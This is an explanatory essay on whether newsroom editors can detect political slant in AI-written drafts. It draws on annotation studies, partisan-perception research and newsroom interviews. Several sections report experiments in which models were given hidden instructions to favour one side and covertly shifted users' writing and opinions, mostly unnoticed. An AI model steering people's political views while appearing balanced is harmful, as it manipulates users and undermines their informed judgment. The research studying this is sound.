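Loaded wording ought to be the easiest kind of slant to find, since all the evidence is in the sentence. For *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022), Spinde, Plank and colleagues had eight master's students judge whether the word choice in each of 1,700 sentences from US news articles was biased. The students had detailed guidelines and spent three weeks comparing their answers in group discussions. Online workers without this training had already labelled the same sentences.

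The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is how often annotators disagree and *D*ₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance gives 0. The trained students scored 0.39 and the online workers 0.21. Annotators of earlier datasets had mostly scored between 0 and 0.2.

The students' majority label was "biased" for a little under half of the sentences, so random labels would have differed about half the time. An alpha of 0.39 therefore means two trained students disagreed on roughly three sentences in ten. If every sentence really is either biased or not, and the students made independent mistakes equally often in both directions, each student was wrong about 19% of the time. The same calculation gives about 25% for the online workers. These figures could easily be too low, because mistakes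 that all the annotators shared wouldn't show up as disagreement.

With the same 19% error rate, a larger share of flags would be false alarms in ordinary news than in Spinde and colleagues' sample, which deliberately included many biased sentences. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, cite an estimate that only about 10% of the sentences in news articles are biased. In 100 such sentences, a student with that error rate would flag eight of the ten biased ones and 17 of the 90 unbiased ones, so about two in three flags would be false alarms. The students also spent about 90 seconds on each sentence, while the editor has a minute for the whole housing summary.

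Untrained people seem to flag too much. By majority vote, the online workers called 60% of the sentences biased, compared with 44% for the students. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), by BABE's creator, concludes that online workers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions.

The BABE annotators saw each sentence by itself, which may have made their job harder. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) points out that media bias can be very subtle and usually takes context to find. The annotators of BASIL, Fan and colleagues' dataset, had that context. Two people read 300 articles in sets of three, each set covering one event as reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, without knowing which outlet was which. They marked passages that were biased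 because of their wording (lexical bias) or the information they contained (informational bias).

The two annotators' passages overlapped with an F1 score of 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias (loaded words). Roughly, if each annotator had marked 100 passages for informational bias, 34 would have matched. F1 is not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with alpha. The lower agreement on loaded words is surprising, though they were also rarer. In the final labels, 72% of the biased passages were informational, so a reviewer who looked only for loaded words would miss most of the slant these annotators found.

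When the annotators marked the same passage, they nearly always agreed on the target of the bias (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on whether it was for or against that target (0.84). After discussing their differences, they agreed on final labels that were much closer to each annotator's original labels than the original labels were to each other. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from one annotator missing what the other had noticed. They also disagreed about whether some details were relevant background or an attempt to sway the reader, and settled this by checking whether the other outlets had included the same details. An editor could make a similar check against a rival newspaper's report of the housing debate.

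Readers may find slant harder to notice in a model's even-toned prose than in a journalist's. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, asked six people to rate 11 news articles along with versions that GPT-4o had edited or written afresh. The raters tended to find the edited versions more neutral and, on average, more factual than the originals. The researchers worry that a neutral tone can exclude relevant voices and make dubious claims more convincing. The sample was small and the articles were hand-picked, so the results only justify running a larger study.

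This evidence mostly supports the third premise. People whose only task was to watch engine gauges caught nearly every failure, but trained annotators whose only task was to judge sentences often disagreed about which were biased. The premise fails for outright insults, which presumably everyone would flag. The datasets provide no direct evidence about omissions, because annotators can't highlight a passage that isn't there.

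### What partisans see

Fan and colleagues noticed that their annotators sometimes marked a policy they disliked as bias. A liberal annotator, for instance, might see a factual statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as biased against that politician.

Committed partisans can disagree even about which side a report favours. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut and Israel's responsibility for it. The students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the same footage favoured the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

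Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations and found some support for both. Partisans may agree about what a report contains but disagree about what would be fair. An editor who thinks housing subsidies are obviously wasteful might feel that a summary giving both sides equal space is too generous to the opposition. Partisans may also perceive the content differently. The pro-Israeli students estimated that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while the pro-Arab students estimated 26%. If two editors perceive the content differently, even a precise written standard of fairness wouldn't make them agree.

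The tendency to see hostile bias depends on how much people care about the issue. In their earlier pilot studies, Vallone and colleagues gave articles about the 1980 US presidential election to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, few of whom felt strongly about either man, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Later researchers have found the tendency on many other subjects, usually more strongly among people more involved in the issue. An editor who doesn't care about housing policy may show little of it, but is also less likely to know what the opposition argued.

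Liberals and conservatives seem about equally prone to partisan bias, the tendency to judge information more favourably when it suits one's politics. Ditto (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled studies of this bias and found an average correlation of 0.245, with 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. So a newspaper can't avoid the bias by hiring reviewers from whichever side it considers more reasonable.

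The same preference can lead decision-makers to follow an algorithm's advice mainly where it matches what they already believe, which researchers call *selective adherence*. The experiments on teachers' contracts that Romeo and Conti reviewed tested this with ethnic stereotypes rather than policy views, so applying it to politics is an extrapolation. If it does apply, an editor who favours the cut would readily accept a draft that omits the opposition's argument, but would check the record when a draft omits the government's.

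### Research that confirms the draft

Looking things up can make an editor more confident in a wrong draft, even though it should protect against accepting one. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. The freelancers first saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always (the true figure was 75%). They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

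On average, the research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a second group, who received a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took evidence for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. An editor could easily do this with the housing summary by checking the record, finding that the opposition will vote no, as the draft says, and approving the draft without reading on to find out why.

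The experiment doesn't prove that seeing GPT-4's answer caused the mistakes. Questions that mislead a model may also mislead someone searching the web. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers got 73% of the questions right, almost exactly the same share as the freelancers who saw them. People were also confirming a belief that the model is usually right, which isn't a political belief. An editor could hold a political belief as well.

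In a separate experiment, 192 people discussed similar questions with an older model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who had read both sides moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not reliably higher. The newsroom equivalent would be reading each party's case before seeing the draft.

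### When both parties see the same slant

Democrats and Republicans can agree about which way a text leans. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), both groups thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. In a later round, Hall writes, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in all five major models, but Democrats still saw it in three of them.

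Democrats called many of these answers slanted even though the answers suited them. This is evidence that judgments of slant depend partly on the text, not only on the reader's own views.

It is less helpful for predicting what an editor will catch, because many of the questions invited the model to take a side, whereas the housing summary doesn't argue for anything. One question asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that the country should abolish it. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether the death penalty deters crime, and people rated it as left-leaning. They may have noticed these omissions, or only that the model was arguing for abolition.

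The agreement was also between averages of thousands of ratings. If 101 people judge independently which way an answer leans, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A survey can therefore reliably detect a slant that most individuals can't, so its result doesn't show that the one or two editors at a newspaper would detect it.

Comparison seems to help individuals too. The annotators of BASIL ranked the three articles in each set from most liberal to most conservative, and reversed the expected order in only 17 sets out of 100, far fewer than if they had guessed. They could usually tell which article leaned further left, even though they could not agree on which passages were biased. An editor might also be able to do this with two drafts of the same story, but editors normally see only one.

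A partisan may also notice what a neutral reader misses. An editor who has argued against cutting housing subsidies already knows the point about emergency shelter, and would probably notice at once if it were missing. This knowledge raises the editor's *d′* for that omission, whereas resentment towards the government only lowers the criterion.

When people see bias in news coverage, it can be hard to tell whether they are drawing on knowledge or resentment. In the Beirut study, the neutral students gave the coverage an average of 3.8 and estimated that 54% of the references to Israel were unfavourable, much closer to the pro-Israeli students' judgements than to the pro-Arab students'. Perhaps the pro-Israeli students were partly right about the footage. But students on both sides who said they knew more about the crisis also saw more bias against their own side. If knowledge simply made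 people better judges, the best-informed students on the two sides should have been closer to agreement.

### A low catch rate and a lopsided one

A reviewer's politics might change which slant the reviewer catches without changing how much they catch overall. Reviewer A in the first section had a *d′* of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.5, and caught 60% of slanted drafts. If A is a partisan with a criterion of 0.25 for drafts slanted against A's own party and 0.75 for drafts slanted in its favour, A catches 69% of the hostile drafts and 50% of the friendly ones. The gap of half a standard deviation between the two criteria corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.245, although Ditto's studies did not measure criteria for flagging text.

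If a model produces 100 slanted drafts, 50 in each direction, an impartial reviewer who catches 60% of each kind lets through 20 of each. The partisan reviewer lets through about 15 that are hostile to their party and 25 that are friendly to it. The total is the same, but human review has made the newspaper's coverage lean towards the reviewer's party, even though the model did not lean overall.

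The result is different if the model itself leans. Suppose 80 of the 100 slanted drafts favour the left. A right-leaning reviewer with these criteria catches about 65 of the 100, and a left-leaning one about 54. The right-leaning reviewer does better here without being any more perceptive, because most of the drafts happen to be slanted in the direction that this reviewer finds suspicious. If the newspaper switched to a model that leaned right, the left-leaning reviewer would have the advantage. (This treats the reviewers' politics as fixed, although reading slanted drafts every day might change them.)

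Software that looks for slant can also be better at detecting it on one side than the other. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that language models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" news content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A newspaper that looked only at the average of those figures would know that the models miss most slanted text, but not that they miss nearly all the "Far Right" content.

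## Experiments with people who read or write with slanted models

A reviewer's politics can affect which slanted drafts they catch, and reading those drafts may also affect their politics. Researchers have studied this by secretly making a language model favour one side, having people work with it, and measuring what they wrote or believed afterwards. These experiments are the closest so far to human review of slanted text, although most participants were writing or chatting rather than reviewing.

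### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The first demonstration came from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences for a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused.

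The researchers slanted the assistant with hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society or, for other participants, why it is bad. They had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model's text supported the opposite view when the writer argued strongly for it. Judges read a sample of the model's complete sentences and found that 86% supported the intended side.

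People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured, whether that was for or against social media. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but notable after only a few minutes of using autocomplete.

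Some participants were presumably just saving effort, but that can't explain everything. On average they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted the text of the fastest writers by 0.38 and that of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. If extra time works the same way for editors, it would reduce the problem without removing it. (The slower writers chose to be slow, so they may have differed in other ways too.)

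Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions that the researchers had programmed to favour it. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

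A third group had no autocomplete and instead read a list of the model's arguments before writing. The autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views more than the list did. An editor who reads a finished draft is more like the people who read the list, so the half-point shift probably overstates the effect on an editor.

The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This improved on the 2023 experiment, which asked people about their earlier opinions only after they had written. The suggestions, this time from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People's opinions again shifted towards the views the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not change.

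### Planning a budget with a partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to the housing dispute. They asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each person showed a first plan to a chatbot, discussed it for at least three exchanges, and submitted a final plan. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

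Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Both groups moved towards the chatbot's political side even though it was the opposite of their own.

In a second task, the same people used the chatbot to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. The results were less consistent than in the first task. The conservative chatbot reduced both parties' support for policies that liberals usually favour, but the liberal chatbot raised it no more than the neutral one did. The chatbot that the researchers labelled "neutral", meaning it had no partisan instructions, had itself moved people in a liberal direction.

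Fisher and colleagues analysed the budget conversations and found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the three chatbots used. The chatbots differed in what they emphasised, which is slant by selection, as in the housing summary. The conservative one brought up citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one brought up equity and vulnerable residents.

### How many people noticed

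In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people whether the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Of those whose opinion the suggestions supported, 10% disagreed, compared with 30% of those whose opinion they opposed. Most people in both groups did not object, even though the suggestions favored one side nearly all the time. In the later autocomplete experiments, roughly three-quarters of people called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

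People noticed bias more often in the partisan chatbots. When Fisher and colleagues asked directly whether the model was biased, 54% of the people with a partisan chatbot said it definitely or probably was.

A newspaper could not use any of these figures as a catch rate. "Balanced and reasonable" combines two questions, so someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible might well have agreed. The 54% is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, which is the share of people with the neutral chatbot who also called it biased. If that rate were about half, people could not tell the difference at all, and if it were only 10%, their *d′* would be about 1.4. The direct question probably also made people more willing to say yes, which is a change of criterion.

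People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't. This seems to count against human review as a safeguard, but Fisher and colleagues warn that the test may have been too weak to find a difference. Some people may also have noticed the bias because the chatbot was pushing them hard. Knowledge of AI looked slightly more protective. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were swayed less on the topics that conservatives favour. The other signs of protection were weak, and the study didn't assign people to learn about AI, so the finding justifies an experiment on training but not an expectation that training would work.

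### How a text can move the standard

An operator who has ignored an engine gauge all morning can still look at it and see that the needle is too high, because the red line on the dial hasn't moved. An editor judging political text has no such fixed mark and relies on a sense of what the dispute is about and what each side could fairly expect to see in print. Reading the draft can change that sense while the editor is using it to judge the draft.

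A shift in an editor's standard is different from automation bias. An editor with automation bias knows that a fair summary of the housing debate would include both sides' reasons, but relies on the draft instead of checking for them. If the editor's standard has shifted, they check the draft carefully and find nothing wrong. They may read the opposition's speech about emergency shelters and decide it was a side issue, because the draft has already presented the debate as one about borrowing.

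Interviews with writers suggest how this could happen. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote with an opinionated assistant, then explained what they had been thinking as they watched a replay of their session. The suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they wanted to say. They stopped generating ideas and started considering whether they agreed with the suggested one. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

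An editor who asks only whether each sentence of the housing summary is wrong will approve the whole thing.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more suggestions people saw about a topic, the more they wrote about it, including in the text they typed themselves. Part of this correlation may have arisen because the assistant continued what people had already written. Someone who had begun a paragraph on cyberbullying would have received suggestions about cyberbullying.

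Why would people's opinions move even if they rejected the suggestions? Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause, and she offered three candidates:

- People adjust their attitudes to avoid a conflict with what they have written.
- People infer their attitudes from what they have written.
- The assistant's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards.

The first two depend on having written something, so they should affect an editor who approves another person's draft less than they affect its author. The third could affect anyone who reads the draft. Gradual persuasion seems less likely, since Jakesch and colleagues found that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence and didn't lean further as they went on.

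The evidence that slanted models change people's idea of balance is still indirect. The surveys measured people's opinions about social media or fracking, not their views of what a balanced text on the subject would contain. Someone can come to favour standardised testing and still recognise a one-sided essay about it. People who called the suggestions balanced may also have had that idea of balance before the experiment.

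Giving reviewers a balanced draft would help distinguish a shifted standard from automation bias. The reviewer described earlier, with a *d′* of 2 and a neutral criterion, catches 84% of drafts that favour the government. Suppose that weeks of such drafts shift the reviewer's idea of a balanced summary half a standard deviation towards the government.

| | Original standard | Moved standard |
|---|---|---|
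| Pro-government drafts caught | 84% | 69% |
| Balanced drafts wrongly flagged as pro-government | 16% | 7% |
| Balanced drafts wrongly flagged as pro-opposition | 16% | 31% |

A general reluctance to flag would lower all three figures. A shift in reviewers' standard of fairness would raise the last one, because a balanced summary would then look too kind to the opposition. Automation bias gives no reason to expect that rise, particularly if a colleague wrote the balanced summary by hand. No published study appears to have run this test.

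If slanted models do shift editors' standards, the remedies for automation bias will be less effective than hoped. Making editors open the record or giving them more time helps much more when they aren't applying a standard than when they are applying the wrong one. Mor Naaman, who worked on all of the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. An editor who wrote down each side's main argument before reading the AI's text would at least have a record of their original standard.

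### Do warnings help?

In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they started writing and others just afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Scientific American).

Warnings about bias have worked better with chatbots. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued against one such belief over three rounds of conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A warning that the model leaned against the person's own party, with details of its maker's political ties,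 reduced this drop by 28%, and a milder version reduced it by 23%. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote and argued more.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, from September 2026, likewise reports that warnings gave some protection. Participants in the paper's two studies were told that someone can instruct a model to persuade them and that the model may therefore give selective information. Some participants in the second study also learned which side the model would take.

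These results may not conflict with the failed warnings. A chatbot that argues with people is plainly trying to persuade them, and they can argue back, whereas autocomplete finishes their own sentences and gives them no opponent to resist. The autocomplete experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. If it had about 270 people in each of four groups, and individual changes in attitude had a standard deviation of one point, cutting a shift of just under half a point by 28% would make a difference of only about 0.13 points. An experiment of that size would miss such a difference more often than not.

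The more serious problem for an editor is that the successful warning led people to resist mostly good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructed the model to argue for the consensus among economists and not to make up evidence. A warning that "this model leans left" might therefore lead a right-leaning editor to flag more of its drafts, whether slanted or sound. A warning that also listed what to look for, such as missing arguments from one side, might improve *d′*, but these experiments did not test that.

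### When people edit a model's draft

The task in Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026) was much closer to human review. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on each of three political proposals. For each proposal, one of three ordinary models from 2025, with no instruction to take a side, then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. The researchers asked people to edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion.

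Writers edited the AI version of their paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. Yet when 10,017 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them, they rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions, on a 100-point scale. The AI versions included any edits the writers had made, and the comparison excluded cases where a writer preferred their own paragraph. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

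Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is at best a weak safeguard against more opinionated political writing. A follow-up with 669 writers supports this conclusion. Pop-up messages had no reliable effect on how often people edited, even though some of the messages said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme.

The 23% doesn't measure how often writers caught a problem, because nobody established which paragraphs needed editing. A shift of 4.5 points out of 100 is also small enough that a writer could notice it and sensibly leave it alone, especially if the paragraph was clearer than their own. Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own version did. They may have been right, but one would expect the same answer from people whose opinions had just shifted.

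The distortion pushed people towards stronger versions of their own views rather than towards one party. But these writers knew the opinions in question better than anyone else, because the opinions were their own and they had written them down minutes earlier. Few editors have that advantage. An editor checking a summary of someone else's speech, for example, knows less about the views being summarised.

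In one small related study of professionals, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two journalists used AI to help turn articles into scripts for short news videos. An editor found six major and eight minor errors in their work. According to the paper, AI introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones. When the editor asked about the odd phrase "training my own railings" in one script, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

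That reply is an example of a text changing a professional's idea of what is normal, but it concerns a clumsy phrase, and the study was not about political slant. We also can't calculate what share of errors the journalists caught from the number that survived without knowing how many they fixed.

### From users to editors

No published experiment appears to have given professional editors slanted drafts and measured how many they corrected. Predicting what editors would do therefore requires adjusting the results from users, and some adjustments would raise the predicted number of corrections while others would lower it.

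Editors should catch more bias than these participants did because checking is their job. Most participants had no instruction to look for bias and were giving their own opinions, so it was reasonable for them to ask whether they agreed with the text. A newspaper can tell its editors to ask whether both sides would recognise the summary as fair, and can give them the record of the debate. Editors also have more to lose from a bad summary than someone earning a few dollars for a survey. However, the writers who were told to edit seldom edited much.

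Knowledge of politics should help too. Fisher and colleagues chose topics that few people knew about, and an experienced political editor is less likely to adopt a chatbot's view of housing policy than someone who has never thought about it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a study of 336 people who talked to chatbots with a political stance, suggests that moderate and open-minded people were the most easily convinced, while people with extreme views sometimes became more entrenched. Newspapers want open-minded editors, but that openness may make them somewhat easier to persuade.

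The slant in the experiments was usually much stronger than what a newspaper would get from an ordinary model. Milder slant should move editors' opinions less, so the results are a poor guide to how far those opinions would shift. Milder slant should also be harder to catch. If most people accept a model that argues for one side in 86% of its sentences, they are unlikely to notice one that gives the government an extra clause.

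Ordinary models add this milder kind of slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models to improve people's social media posts. Gemma 3, a small Google model, shifted the opinions in the posts on every topic tested, usually towards support. Models tended to shift posts towards the positions the models gave when asked directly, even when instructed to preserve the meaning.

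The long-term effect is the hardest to predict. The experiments lasted minutes, while an editor may read drafts from the same model for years. Williams-Ceci's experiments could not show whether the shift in attitudes fades within weeks or builds up with repeated exposure. If it fades quickly, reading other newspapers for the rest of the day may be enough to protect an editor.

Even a tiny effect matters if it builds up. Suppose every draft favours the government to the same degree, and each one moves the editor's idea of balance 2% of the remaining distance towards the drafts. After 50 drafts, the editor's idea of balance will have moved about 64% of the way. The reviewer in the table, who began by catching 84% of such drafts, would then catch about 39%. The 2% is invented, and a ten-minute experiment would have almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

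Long experience could also help, but only if editors find enough of the omissions to learn what to look for.

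## Human review in newsrooms and in law

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of the roughly 200 articles the paper publishes every day, and a second model checks the suggestions before any person does. Trattner reports that in October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

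The one-in-six figure is the share of attempts that the second model flagged, not the share of faults it caught. If 10% of the attempts were faulty, at least 40% of the rejections were false alarms. If 30% were faulty, the second model missed at least 44% of the faults. A rejected headline is also not necessarily slanted. "Government cuts housing support" and "Government acts to hold down borrowing" could both be accurate headlines for the same vote, and a model can't choose between them until someone gives it a standard of fairness.

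### The reporter who wrote the story

Conditions for human review are close to ideal at Bergens Tidende, where reporters check the summaries of their own stories before an editor does. The reporter knows the material and has already decided what matters most in it, so the summary is unlikely to change the standard they judge it by.

The workload is also manageable. VG's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, so at a minute or two each, the editors' share of the checking takes 15 to 40 minutes. If VG instead published 200 summaries a day of debates that nobody in the newsroom had attended, and each took 15 minutes to check against the record, checking them would take 50 hours a day.

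Office workers who check AI output report losing much more time. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. In another survey, 1,150 American employees reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. These figures are self-reported and concern longer documents, so they aren't directly comparable, but Trattner's explanation is plausible, namely that the office workers often hadn't done the original work.

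Jan Stian Vold's guess that one summary in ten needs a fix covers only the faults that somebody noticed. If reporters and editors catch 80% of faulty summaries, one summary in eight is faulty and 2.5% of all summaries go out uncorrected. If they catch half, one in five is faulty and 10% go out uncorrected. As far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries. That is fairly good evidence that invented facts are not getting through, because the people concerned would probably complain, but weaker evidence that arguments are not being left out.

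Vold told Trattner that the summaries "almost never" contain hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, the group that owns both newspapers, called hallucinations "surprisingly common". She was talking about AI-generated content in general. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors, or that someone who knows the material may find the errors faster, and he can't tell which matters more. An editor approving a summary of an unfamiliar debate would benefit from the narrow task but would not have the knowledge. (Schibsted Media also helps to fund Trattner's research centre.)

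Even a reporter's check can miss political slant, because the reporter compares the summary with the story, not with the debate it covered. If the story left out the opposition's argument about emergency shelter, a faithful summary will leave it out too, and the reporter will approve the summary.

### Editors under strain

The Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for *From guidelines to architecture*. Almost every newsroom still regarded human oversight as its main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several interviewees described it as a strain. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish public broadcaster YLE, worried that the work falls on middle managers who are already "super packed". Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, said her colleagues get tired from having to check AI-assisted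 text very closely, including text they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. Scroll now limits how much of this text its staff have to review.

Scroll's limit makes sense given the complacency experiments, but it conflicts with a common reason for using AI, which is to save time. The institute cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success, with 42% reporting time saved. Thorough checking reduces the time saved, so a newsroom that uses this measure will count it against AI's success.

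A shorter review queue won't help journalists notice what their whole newsroom overlooks. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, recalled that half the country was furious with the status quo and the newsroom didn't see it, because "we're all living inside the M25", the motorway around London. Those journalists would presumably have had the same blind spot when checking a model's summary of the campaign, so adding more of them would have done little good.

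Extra reviewers who check each text separately can't find bias that shows only across many texts. James Fletcher, the BBC's responsible AI lead, gave the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns more often than female ones. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, wants people to check each text and also look for patterns across a model's output.

Newsroom policies don't give reviewers much help with either problem. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a summary of research by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, reports that policies emphasise human supervision and verification but are ill equipped to deal with subtle biases in tools bought from other companies. The Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* reports that these policies also rarely explain how supervision should work in practice. A few outlets are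 moving away from human supervision. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes five, in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy, that use AI agents to report, edit and publish.

### Mistakes that editors published

Press Gazette, a British magazine about the news business, keeps a list of cases in which journalists' use of AI has gone wrong. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, includes these:

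- The New York Times published a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. He had not said the words.
- The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. It had no suspicions until the supposed author sent an invoice in a different name.
- Wired had fallen for a fake freelance journalist, "Margaux Blanchard", in 2025, and discovered the deception in the same way.
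- Crikey, an Australian news site, took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in the editing process, which its policy did not allow.

The Poilievre quotation is the most useful case for judging human review of political text. The words summarised his views, so an editor who knew those views may have found the quotation believable. Comparing it with a recording or transcript would have exposed it, but reading the article carefully probably would not have. In the other cases, the editors thought they were reading a person's unaided work, so those cases are poor evidence of how well editors check text they know came from a model.

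All four cases involve something an outsider can establish, such as words a politician never said or a writer who doesn't exist. None involves slanted text. A housing summary that omits the opposition's argument contains no false quotation and breaks no rule on the use of AI, so such summaries could be common and still never appear on a list like this one.

The list can't provide a catch rate for the other faults either. Suppose 30 faulty AI texts get past editors in a year and somebody exposes all of them. The list will have 30 entries whether the editors stopped another 970 or none, although the catch rate is 97% in the first case and zero in the second. Tobitt mentions that commissioning editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication, but newsrooms have little reason to announce each catch.

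### When the reader is the only reviewer

A voter who asks a chatbot about an election gets an answer that no editor has seen. In September 2026, Politico published a test of seven chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The prompts involved 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the answer itself.

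A reader who saw The Alaska Navigator, The Alaska Independent and the Juneau Independent named under an answer would have had to look up each publisher to learn that the first two were partisan projects. The Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator, and an organisation called American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent. The Juneau Independent, which reported who was behind the two sites, is not connected to The Alaska Independent despite the similar name.

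Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the chatbots may simply have found more of their articles.

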